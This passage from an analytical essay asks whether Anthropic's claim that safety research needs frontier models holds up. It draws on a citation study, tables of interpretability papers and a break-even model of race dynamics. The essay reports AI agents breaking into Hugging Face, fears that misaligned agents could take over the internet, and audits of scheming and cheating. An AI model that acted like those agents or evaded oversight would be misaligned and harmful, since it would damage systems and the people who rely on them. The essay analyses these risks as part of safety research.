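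Researchers at frontier labs contributed to 36.3% of the papers with known affiliations, but to 52.0% of the highly cited ones. Nine of the labs' 148 scored papers were frontier-dependent, compared with three of the 280 from everyone else.

These results support Anthropic more than any others in the study, but they support a weaker claim than the one in its essay. Highly cited papers differ from the rest mostly in scoring 3 rather than 2, so better models usually helped but weren't necessary. The citation results also cover all of safety research. If papers on evaluations attract more citations than papers on interpretability, the median could rise even if influential interpretability papers relied on capable models no more than other interpretability papers did.

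Citations are a poor measure of importance. A paper about a famous company's newest model gets attention for that reason alone, and 268 of the 477 scored publications date from 2025, so they had little time to collect citations before the count in August 2026. But some researchers' accounts also suggest that work on current models is influential. When Nanda explained why his team at Google DeepMind had changed direction, he began with Anthropic's interpretability work on whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognises tests.

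### Checks on the scoring

The study's author scored ten of the papers by hand and agreed with the language model on five. On each of the other five, one gave a 2 and the other a 3, and the language model gave the higher score on four of them. The study may therefore slightly overstate how often better models helped.

The hand check gives almost no information about the 13 frontier-dependent papers, because none of the ten papers checked received a 4 from either scorer. If 2.7% of papers should score a 4, a random sample of ten has about a 76% chance of containing none.

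In a second check, the language model scored the same 100 papers under three sets of instructions. The normal instructions and a stricter version produced no 4s, while a more lenient version produced five. Five in a hundred is still rare, so the main conclusion holds. But at that rate the full collection would contain about 25 frontier-dependent papers, so the 2.7% figure is less precise than it looks.

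### Why past research is an imperfect test

Researchers choose questions they can answer with the models they have. A university group with a 7-billion-parameter model will study something that model does, and its paper will score 2. If most researchers were in that position, frontier-dependent papers would be rare even if the most important questions required a frontier model.

The results for frontier labs partly answer this objection. Their researchers can often use the best models, but only 6.1% of their papers were frontier-dependent. However, the study could include only published work, and labs have commercial and security reasons to keep some research private. Work that depends on an unreleased model is probably the most likely to stay private.

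The opposite error is also possible, because a paper can score 4 even if a weaker model would have been enough. One of the 13 is OpenAI's 2024 paper on deliberative alignment, a method that trains a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers. The paper used o1, then a frontier model, and didn't establish its main result on any weaker model. It would take a new experiment to find out whether the method would have worked on a weaker reasoning model.

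The models that count as below the frontier also change each year. Chinchilla was among the best models of 2022, and researchers now routinely use open models of its size. The share of papers scoring 1 or 2 fell from 88.0% for 2019–2022 to 61.3% in 2023, which the study suggests may be due to the arrival of capable chat models. That share then stayed roughly level, while the share scoring 4 fell from 6.5% in 2023 to 1.9% in 2025. Safety researchers benefited from one large advance in capability but have not needed to move to each new model since.

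### The models in Anthropic's own papers

Anthropic's own papers provide a second check that doesn't rely on a language model's scores. Its interpretability team publishes most of its research on the Transformer Circuits Thread website. RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, an automated relay of the site's feed, lists what appeared there up to 6 July 2026.

The table includes the full papers from that list that introduced a major method or finding. It leaves out monthly updates, short notes, tools, essays, one paper on redesigning neurons, and papers that mainly follow up on another paper in the table. It adds two works that Anthropic published elsewhere in 2025, its research on persona vectors and *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*.

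Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) studied how Claude represents emotion concepts. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained models to describe activations in words.

The table treats Sonnet, the middle size of Claude, as close behind the frontier and Haiku, the smallest, as below it.

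| Year | Research | Main models studied | At the frontier then? | Central result also shown on a small or open model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Elhage and colleagues, transformer circuits | Transformers with up to two layers | No | Yes |
| 2022 | Olsson and colleagues, induction heads | 34 transformers, up to 13 billion parameters | No | Yes, with the best evidence from the smallest |
| 2022 | Elhage and colleagues, superposition | Toy networks | No | Yes |
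| 2023 | Bricken and colleagues, sparse autoencoders | One-layer transformer | No | Yes |
| 2024 | Templeton and colleagues, sparse autoencoders at scale | Claude 3 Sonnet | Close behind | Partly: the method works on Gemma 2 |
| 2025 | Ameisen and colleagues, circuit tracing | 18-layer model, Claude 3.5 Haiku | No | Yes |
| 2025 | Lindsey and colleagues, circuits in Haiku | Claude 3.5 Haiku | No | Partly: some of the circuits |
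| 2025 | Anthropic, open-source circuit tracing | Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B | No | Yes |
| 2025 | Persona vectors | Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B | No | Yes |
| 2025 | Lindsey, introspection | Nine Claude models, up to Opus 4.1 | Yes | Partly: detection of injected concepts |
| 2026 | Sofroniew and colleagues, emotion concepts | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Close behind | Partly: the geometry |
| 2026 | Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, natural language autoencoders | Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 | Yes | Partly: the method works on Gemma 3 27B |
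| 2026 | *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the J-space | Mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Close behind | Yes, on Qwen 3.6 27B |

Only two of the thirteen entries studied a frontier model, and three more studied a model close to the frontier. The central result also holds for a small or open model in eight entries, and holds in part in the other five.

The three papers from before the March 2023 essay all used models well below the frontier, although Anthropic could already study larger ones. Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* lists Garcon, the company's tooling for interpretability on large models, in December 2021, the same month as the paper on two-layer transformers. The seven papers from the site since 2024 all used Claude, but the team kept working with toy models too. Two toy-model papers from the summer of 2025 are among the follow-ups that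 the table leaves out.

### Safety research on small open models

Persona vectors are a counterexample to the footnote's claim that Anthropic has to develop its own systems for interpretability. They are directions in a model's activations that correspond to character traits, such as a tendency to flatter. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the method, researchers start from a description of the trait in ordinary language and automatically collect activations with and without the trait. The vector is the difference between the two averages:

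$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{trait}} - \bar{h}_{\text{no trait}}.$$

Steering with the vector $v$ strengthens the trait, and steering in the opposite direction suppresses it. Researchers can also use $v$ to monitor a model for the trait or to counteract unwanted changes from fine-tuning. This practical safety research required access to the models' internals, but Anthropic's researchers did it on models with 7 and 8 billion parameters that other companies had built.

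Anthropic published its circuit-tracing method in March 2025 and released tools for two open models, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2, in May. Participants in its fellowship programme led the work with the research group Decode, and the Gemma graphs relied on transcoders from Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope. The main tutorial replicates findings from the Haiku research and runs on free online hardware, according to PyPI's *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability*. The published examples include multi-step reasoning and concepts shared between languages, but they cover far less than the Haiku paper.

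### What outsiders could repeat

The emotion research is a good test of how much the results depend on Claude, because two teams repeated parts of it on quite different models. Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about 171 emotions and recorded its activations as it read them. The researchers computed a vector for each emotion by subtracting the average activations over all emotions from the average for that emotion's stories. The vectors differed mainly in valence (how pleasant an emotion is) and next in arousal (how intense it is).

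Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, applied the same procedure to the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2. The main axis accounted for 26.7% of the variation between emotions, compared with about 27% in Claude, and its correlation with human valence ratings was 0.72, compared with 0.81 in Claude. The arousal axis matched human ratings about as well as Claude's did, but only in late layers and with all 171 emotions included, so Hollowell did not count that result as replicated.

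Much of this structure requires no advanced processing. Hollowell found a valence correlation of 0.48 in Gemma's token embeddings, the fixed vectors that represent words before the first layer processes them. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) reports valence correlations of up to 0.76 in Apertus-8B and 0.83 in Gemma-4-E4B. These are the best results from several layers, whereas Hollowell chose the layer in advance, so they aren't evidence that the smaller models match human ratings better.

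Hollowell still relied on a capable model, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the 205,200 stories. But generating them requires only ordinary API access, and the Apertus and Gemma-4 experiments used stories written by those two small models. Hollowell did not try to reproduce the original finding that matters most for safety, which is that changing Claude's emotion vectors could make it misbehave. A base model, such as the one Hollowell used, has no assistant character whose behavior could change.

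*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a set of responses that Anthropic invited and published at the same time as the original J-space paper, includes Nanda's replication of the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. In Claude, replacing an intermediate step such as "France" changed the answer more than replacing the answer "Paris" directly, which counts against the idea that both just reflect a general direction for French things. But for some of the Qwen prompts, the two replacements worked about equally well. Nanda also said he would like to use the lens to audit Gemini, a frontier model.

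Replications can follow quickly. GreaterWrong lists an open-source replication of Anthropic's crosscoders two days after the original appeared in October 2024. Crosscoders are relatives of the sparse autoencoder that find features shared across layers or models. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* cites a replication of Anthropic's 2025 introspection paper, done the same year on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. It also cites later work in which light fine-tuning let models detect injected concepts with up to 95.5% accuracy and name 71.2% of concepts they had not trained on.

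But repeating a result is easier than discovering it. Outside researchers knew what to look for because Anthropic had already found introspection in Claude. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues saw almost no sign of it in Qwen's answers until they added an explanation to the prompt, so a researcher who had started with Qwen might easily have concluded there was nothing to find. So the open-model results can't show that someone would have found the effect as early without Claude.

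### Finding a fault in one particular model

Natural language autoencoders are the hardest case in the table to separate from capable models. The method uses two copies of the model under study. The first receives an activation $h$ and writes a text $z$ about it, and the second tries to reconstruct the activation from the text alone. Training reduces the average error

$$\lVert h - \hat{h}(z) \rVert^2,$$

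where $\hat{h}(z)$ is the reconstruction. A model that can't write a sensible description is useless for this, much as a weak model is useless for Debate. Before the main training, the researchers also train both copies on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5.

However, models well below the frontier have the required ability. The main training on the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 took a day and a half on 16 specialised chips and raised the share of variance explained from 38% to 71%, compared with 60–80% for the Claude versions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released trained versions for open models, and report that a researcher named Chalnev independently developed a closely related method. Two other researchers had proposed a similar design in 2023.

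The explanations can contain false details, so the team checked them by other means. In one case from the audit of Opus 4.6, an early version of the model sometimes answered English requests in Russian. The explanations suggested it had fixed on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training examples in which the request had been translated into English but the answer had not.

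The method could have come from work on Gemma, but the fault was in Opus 4.6, so the researchers had to study that model. They needed Anthropic's training data as well as the model's weights to trace the fault to its source.

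## Whether the argument licenses a race

Anthropic's researchers had to study Claude Opus 4.6 to find out why it answered English requests in Russian, but they faced that problem only because Anthropic had built the model. The need to audit a model can't by itself justify building it. The justification depends on the argument's fifth step, which holds that the benefit to interpretability of having access to frontier models outweighs the harm of bringing dangerous AI closer by building them. Someone who accepts everything Anthropic wrote about scale and access can still reject this step and conclude that the company should not build such models.

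### No stopping point

The 2023 argument applies equally at every level of capability, so it sets no limit on how capable a lab's models should become. If researchers need the most capable models to study their dangers, they will need the next generation as soon as it exists, and the same reasoning then supports building the one after that. Anthropic promised to tie further development to safety standards, but any limit would come from that promise.

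Some people thought Anthropic had accepted a much firmer limit. *What could be more topical on the EAF than the theory of change and ethics of Anthropic PBC?*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarizes one critic's allegation that Anthropic's leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that it would release only "second-best" models. Anthropic later released Claude 3 Opus and other models that it described as frontier models.

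Other critics doubt that the company would stop even if it should. The independent researcher Andy Matuschak, in *Anthropic*, his April 2023 notes on the essay, complained that the essay did not discuss anyone's incentives. Founders, funders and employees would all face enormous pressure to accelerate, he wrote, so the claim that they would resist it needed extended justification. He also asked why other labs would pay attention to Anthropic's safety work. He quoted Oliver Habryka of Lightcone, the organisation that runs LessWrong, who thought the plan relied on trusting Anthropic's leaders. Without that trust, Habryka wrote, the company was just "adding another player to an AI arms race".

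The financial incentives have grown much larger since then. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, and was preparing to sell shares to the public while telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. Anthropic listed on Nasdaq that November in an $81 billion offering, according to the Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker*. These incentives don't make the argument wrong, but its fifth step requires a judgement about two quantities that nobody has measured, and people who stand to gain a lot from one answer should not be the only ones making it.

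In *Some Anthropic engineers think AI might end us. Why race ahead?*, Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson makes the more basic complaint that the company's logic is circular and unfalsifiable. Anthropic builds a technology that it admits could kill many people, and defends this by arguing that caution might be even more dangerous. She quotes its June 2026 statement that slowing AI self-improvement would be good, but that if this let "the least cautious actors catch up technologically, it could leave everyone less safe". She concludes that, under this logic, perhaps nothing could make Anthropic stop.

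The argument depends on a premise that evidence could refute, that a less careful rival is close behind, so "circular" isn't quite the right word for it. Without such a rival, Anthropic's own logic would require it to slow down. In Anthropic's opinion there has always been one, so it has never had to slow down on those grounds. Amodei has since written that the company would stop if it came to believe that nobody can build AI safely. Mowshowitz objected that Amodei did not explain why he thinks Anthropic can do it or how he would find out if he were wrong. Olson's complaint will keep its force until Anthropic names a finding that would make it stop.

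### Safety from second place

The remark "you can't do safety from second place" sums up the case for leading the race, but it dates from 2026, not from the 2023 essay. The AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin included it in a list of criticisms of Anthropic, which Mowshowitz published with a long reply from Amodei. Calvin wrote that Anthropic made the remark after the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, but he did not name the speaker.

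*Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the accord, a document of voluntary safety commitments, and that President Trump published it on 29 September. Amodei spoke to reporters after the White House meeting that day. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic CEO cites AI benefits and risks after White House meeting* quotes him as saying that "we can win safely if we do this right". That is a different claim from the line about second place, and there is no good reason to attribute that line to him.

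Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, didn't defend it either. By Mowshowitz's account, he accepted that this item on Calvin's list and two others could have been handled better. He defended a weaker claim about what he calls the "race to the top", in which a company shows that responsible practices are possible and others then copy them. He wrote that this works far better if the company is at the frontier. A footnote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) adds that it still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading, so he does not believe the "can't".

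In his commentary on Amodei's November essay, Mowshowitz argued that Anthropic is running two races, one towards superintelligence and one towards better safety practices, and drawing its rivals into both. That is a bad trade for anyone who thinks, as he does, that even Anthropic's safety practices are badly inadequate. Mowshowitz also gave one item in a weekly round-up the heading "You can do safety from second place". The trade is worse if a company can lead on safety practices from second place or from a tie for first.

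The race to the top partly answers Matuschak's question about other labs. Amodei asks recruits who have turned down other companies to tell those companies which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and he reports that the companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Interpretability may spread in the same way. But a good method can spread without first being demonstrated on a frontier model. Sparse autoencoders first attracted wide interest through work on a one-layer transformer, and OpenAI published its results on GPT-4 only about two weeks after Anthropic published its own on Claude 3 Sonnet, too soon to have copied them.

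Influence is a separate matter from research. A lab three months behind the leader could study almost everything the leader can, but three months later. Whether that delay matters depends on how much being in the lead speeds up research and how much competition for the lead speeds up AI development.

### A break-even calculation

The following calculation is illustrative, since nobody has measured its inputs, but it shows what the fifth step requires. Let $T$ be the number of months before dangerous AI arrives if safety researchers do without frontier models of their own. Suppose that having such models makes interpretability research $k$ times as fast, but that building them brings dangerous AI forward by $a$ months. Researchers then get through $k(T-a)$ months' worth of work instead of $T$. Building the models pays only if

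$$k(T-a) > T, \qquad \text{or} \qquad a < T\left(1-\frac{1}{k}\right).$$

With $T = 60$ and $k = 1.2$, the limit is 10 months. If frontier access makes research a fifth faster but building frontier models brings dangerous AI forward by a year, less interpretability research gets done before dangerous AI arrives.

| Speed-up $k$ | Limit on $a$ if $T$ is 12 months | 24 months | 60 months |
|---|---|---|---|
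| 1.05 | 0.6 months | 1.1 months | 2.9 months |
| 1.2 | 2 months | 4 months | 10 months |
| 1.5 | 4 months | 8 months | 20 months |
| 2 | 6 months | 12 months | 30 months |

The value of $k$ has to describe the whole field, because acceleration takes time away from everyone, while frontier access speeds up only the researchers who have it. If a quarter of the field works 1.2 times as fast and the rest gain nothing, the whole field is only 1.05 times as fast, and the limit for $T = 60$ drops from 10 months to 2.9 months. The limit rises again if researchers with access publish their tools, because others can use them on other models.

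People disagree most loudly about $T$. Sixty months is a fair figure for judging the original decision because it covers March 2023 to March 2028. But a company deciding in December 2026 whether to build its next model may have far less time. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, head of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, expects an intelligence explosion in 2027. It adds that even people who share his fears mostly think the extreme risks are a few years away.

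Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, gives slightly less than even odds that an AI able to automate AI research completely will exist in 2027. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks such forecasts rely too much on benchmarks. He cites data from inside OpenAI and Google suggesting that AI can handle only much shorter tasks in real work than on benchmarks, and argues that the gap between forecasts and reality is growing. At $k = 1.2$, the limit is 2 months if we assume one year and 10 months if we assume five.

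The value of $k$ matters just as much but gets much less attention. Most published interpretability papers did not need a frontier model, which is a reason to put $k$ close to 1 for the field as a whole. But $k$ could be much higher for particular questions, such as introspection, where researchers learned what to look for from capable models. A single number can't capture the possibility that a few such discoveries are worth more than a general speed-up.

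AI models now also help with the research, which raises $k$ but reduces $T$. METR, the outside evaluator, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that progress there, as measured on well-specified tests, had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of help from AI. Mother Jones reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, and Tech Trenches gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times. Suppose this help doubles the speed of interpretability research but also halves the time left, from 60 months to 30. Researchers then do $2 \times 30 = 60$ months' worth of work, the same as without the help. AI assistance improves their chances only if it speeds up interpretability more than it speeds up AI development.

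Nobody can observe $a$ directly, because that would require a history in which Anthropic never built frontier models. Amodei accepts that it is above zero. He wrote in November that there is "a real tension" in his strategy, because being ahead gives a company more influence but also accelerates the field.

The same approach works for the choice between first and second place. Suppose that a fraction $f$ of interpretability research needs the newest model, that the second-placed lab gets such a model $d$ months after the leader, and that the rest of its research loses nothing. Being second then costs the equivalent of $fd$ months of research, so trying to be first pays only if

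$$a < fd,$$

where $a$ is now the number of months by which the struggle for first place brings dangerous AI forward. If a tenth of the research needs the newest model and the gap is three months, the limit is 0.3 months, or about nine days. A lab needs a very good reason to fight for first place if research is all it wants from it.

### If others set the pace

Anthropic's main reply is that it doesn't control $T$. It wrote in 2023 that it "might prefer" progress slow enough to spread the transition over centuries, but had to prepare for what it expected to happen. In TIME's *Anthropic's CEO on Being an Underdog, AI Safety, and Economic Inequality* (2024), Amodei said that if larger models stopped getting better, it would in some ways be good for the world, because "it would restrain everyone at the same time". He has fairly consistently preferred a limit that applies to everybody.

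Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a situation in which every lab might prefer that all of them slow down, but each does better by carrying on, whatever the others do. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made the same point more mildly in WQCS's *Anthropic co-founder says slowing AI is a 'collective action problem'* (2026). He was answering David Sacks, the Trump adviser, who had argued that a company worried about its own unreleased models doesn't need anyone's permission to slow down. Clark replied that Anthropic had slowed down several times, but he did not say what it had slowed, when or for how long.

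Anthropic acted on this reasoning in February 2026. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, had committed it to pause development if its models' capabilities exceeded its ability to keep them safe. Version 3.0 replaced that commitment with "Frontier Safety Roadmaps", goals that the company publishes and grades itself on, according to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* (2026). Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In his view, the world would not be safer if one company paused while the others continued to develop AI rapidly.

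Anthropic had promised this limit in 2023, but the argument itself lacks it. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz read the new version of the policy as a plan rather than a set of commitments, since the company can change it at any time. The policy does call for regular risk reports, and it gives the chief executive, the chief science officer, the board and a trust that helps govern the company a chance to veto big advances in capability. Mowshowitz thought the most likely situation was one missing from the policy's summary chart, in which a strong competitor has worse safety measures and Anthropic has no significant lead. He presumed that Anthropic would then proceed, as long as it thought its own precautions were sufficiently better. The Tech Trenches blogger found Kaplan's logic sound and was worried for that reason, since it meant the commitment could disappear without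 anyone lying.

If rivals would build dangerous AI at nearly the same time anyway, $a$ is small and the fifth step holds easily. But every frontier lab can reason this way. Suppose four labs each bring dangerous AI forward by three months, and four labs help interpretability no more than one would. Each lab compares its own three months with the ten-month limit and decides to go ahead. Together they bring dangerous AI forward by twelve months, which exceeds the limit and leaves interpretability worse off than if none of them had built anything.

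Kaplan's reply is also in tension with the race to the top. Amodei expects other companies to copy Anthropic's good practices, while Kaplan assumed that they would not copy a pause. Both could be right, since companies more readily copy practices that don't hold back their business, and a pause would hold it back about as much as any practice could. But then Anthropic's influence is weakest in getting rivals to give safety researchers more time, which the fifth step depends on.

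Some evidence suggests that labs will slow down on their own for a while. According to Axios, Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI had to pause its model training because its own agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, in July. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that such temporary changes were a good first step. He wanted predictable pacing across all frontier labs that outsiders can verify, because rivals can't rely on ad hoc decisions.

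### Interpretability's race against the models

*The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Amodei's fullest case for this research, describes a race between interpretability and model intelligence. Amodei hoped researchers would develop something like an MRI scan for AI, a check-up with a high probability of finding a wide range of problems, such as tendencies to deceive or to seek power. He would "bet strongly" on interpretability reaching that goal within five to ten years. But he thought AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, and considered it basically unacceptable for humanity to know nothing about how such systems work.

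Amodei knew that, on his two forecasts, powerful AI could arrive before the interpretability research was finished. If it arrived two years after he wrote, researchers would have to do five years' work in two, or 2.5 times as fast as he expected. If the job needed ten years, they would have to work five times as fast. His estimate already assumed that research would continue on its existing course, at a company with its own frontier models. The five to ten years therefore already included whatever Anthropic gained from those models, so that gain could not also close the gap. Amodei did stress that success comes in degrees, so a partly developed MRI would still be worth having.

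His remedies were more researchers and more time. Anthropic aimed for interpretability that could "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, and he urged Google DeepMind and OpenAI to put more resources into the field. He also appealed to academics and independent researchers, because they can study many parts of interpretability "without needing huge computational resources". That appeal is consistent with the publication record, but it fits poorly with the 2023 footnote, because it asks people who would never own a frontier model to work on a problem for which Anthropic had said it needed to build its own.

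He saw controls on chip exports to China as a way to gain time. If democracies had a clear lead, he argued, they could "spend" part of it on improving interpretability before going on to truly powerful AI. He thought even a one- or two-year lead might decide whether the AI MRI essentially works when it is needed. Without a lead, he expected geopolitical pressure to make any slowdown impossible.

This is a better defence of being at the frontier than the one in the 2023 essay, because it explains how a lead could give interpretability more time instead of less. But it depends on the leader slowing down at some point. It also concerns one group of countries' lead over another, and the United States could lead China without Anthropic leading Google or OpenAI. A race among American companies may extend the country's lead, but it also brings forward the moment when they have to use that lead to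 slow down.

### The two pacing essays

In September 2026, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly, though he did not want them to stop training or technical progress altogether. He gave two reasons. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a large group of misaligned agents would do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. His plan had three stages: evaluators embedded in every frontier company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments.

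Anthropic has often had to explain why it did not support a slowdown earlier. Amodei argues that one would have made little sense in 2023, when models could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He says that using the extra time to study their alignment risks would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and how it goes wrong. He wrote that researchers could greatly reduce the risk if a slowdown gave them even an extra year or two, and they used it for alignment, before models became critically capable.

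Amodei expects interpretability to benefit from a slower pace. Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace* lists it among the areas where companies could then spend more resources, alongside alignment, testing and what Amodei calls operational excellence. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* gives the same list.

The comparison with bacteria works fairly well for scheming and cheating, which audits of recent Claude models have focused on, but badly for interpretability. Biologists learned much of what they know about how genes switch on and off from bacteria. In 2023, Anthropic's team was still trying to explain a one-layer transformer, and the methods it developed there were later applied to production models. The team would have had plenty to do with two more years. Amodei wrote in 2025 that interpretability was behind and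 that a year or two could make the difference, which would have been just as true of years gained in 2023.

The comparison is also a problem for the 2023 essay. If the best models of that time were bacteria, then building them taught safety researchers little about the dangers the third step concerns. Anthropic can answer that nobody can build the informative models without building the uninformative ones first. But then the value of frontier access in 2023 lay in later research, and the acceleration is harder to excuse because its harms came before that research.

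Amodei is more open about those drawbacks in the November essay. He insists that the race to the top does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He still regards a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", but he thinks the most dangerous period has begun and that companies must slow down enough to get through it safely. He proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that builds its own successors, and pacing of frontier development.

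### Six weeks and fourteen days

Along with the November essay, Anthropic announced that it was delaying pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that no incident prompted the delay, and that the company will extend it if it isn't satisfied by January. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American frontier labs are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Google did not join in, and had released four frontier models since mid-October.

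Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses any new frontier model for research on making future models more capable, though it exempts safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend.

For the fifth step, the exemption matters more than the length of the wait. In the 2023 argument, studying a frontier model and using it to speed up the next one go together, but a company can do the first without the second. For two weeks, Anthropic's interpretability researchers can use the best available model while its capabilities researchers cannot. This gives researchers some of the benefit of $k$ with little of the harm from $a$. Two weeks is enough for tools that take little compute, such as probes and the Jacobian lens, but fixing a serious fault would probably take longer.

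Earlier examples of Anthropic's restraint mostly concerned releases. In his reply to Calvin, Amodei wrote that the company had its Mythos models in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June, which probably lost it a significant part of a lead of several months. Holding back a release keeps dangerous abilities from the public but does much less to slow development of the next model, because the company can use the unreleased one in its own research.

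Outsiders can't easily check either of the new measures. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date, and that the company decides when the security and alignment work is good enough. On 26 October, Anthropic's share prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month as a risk to investors. The essay didn't name anyone who would check the 14 days. Anthropic also decides which work counts as safety, and interpretability might or might not count, since Amodei wrote in 2025 that the company would try to apply it commercially for a unique advantage.

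AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as controlling when developers in a given jurisdiction reach a given level of capability. By that standard, rescheduling one company's training run matters only if it changes that date. Suppose, for illustration, that Anthropic's rivals are so close behind that its 42-day delay postpones dangerous AI by only 3 days.

An effect that small would make the delay look trivial, but it would also support Anthropic's reply to its critics, because a company that gains so little time by slowing down may also take little time from the world by keeping up. At the same rate, a three-month slowdown would gain about six days. The earlier calculation put the limit for trying to be first at about nine days if a tenth of interpretability research needs the newest model, so on these numbers being first would be just worth it. If only a twentieth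 needs it, the limit is less than five days and being first would not be worth it. One postponed training run is also a poor guide to what would happen if Anthropic stayed in second place for years, because that could change how much its rivals invest.

### Whether the position has changed

Much of what Amodei wrote in 2026 was already in the 2023 essay, including the preference for slower progress and the tension between being cautious and being close to the frontier. He has never argued for reaching the frontier as fast as possible, and his call for a slowdown is consistent with wanting both capable models and time to study them.

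Amodei's view of what researchers lack has changed. In 2023, Anthropic worried that too much caution would leave careful groups studying systems far behind the frontier. By 2026, Amodei thought that researchers lacked the time to extract all the insight that existing models held. This strengthens the third step, because the models that proved so informative were capable ones. But it weakens the fifth step for future models. If the insight left in existing models is almost endless, a lab that kept its current models and built nothing larger would have interpretability work for years, and the next model would add little to $k$ while still adding to $a$.

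Amodei does not draw that conclusion, and his case against it doesn't depend on interpretability. In his November essay, he gives three reasons for continuing: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, its benefits will be great, and he believes companies can build it safely. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that bound every relevant party. If he would, his case for building the next model depends on China and Anthropic's rivals; otherwise, it depends on the benefits of AI and his confidence that Anthropic can build it safely.
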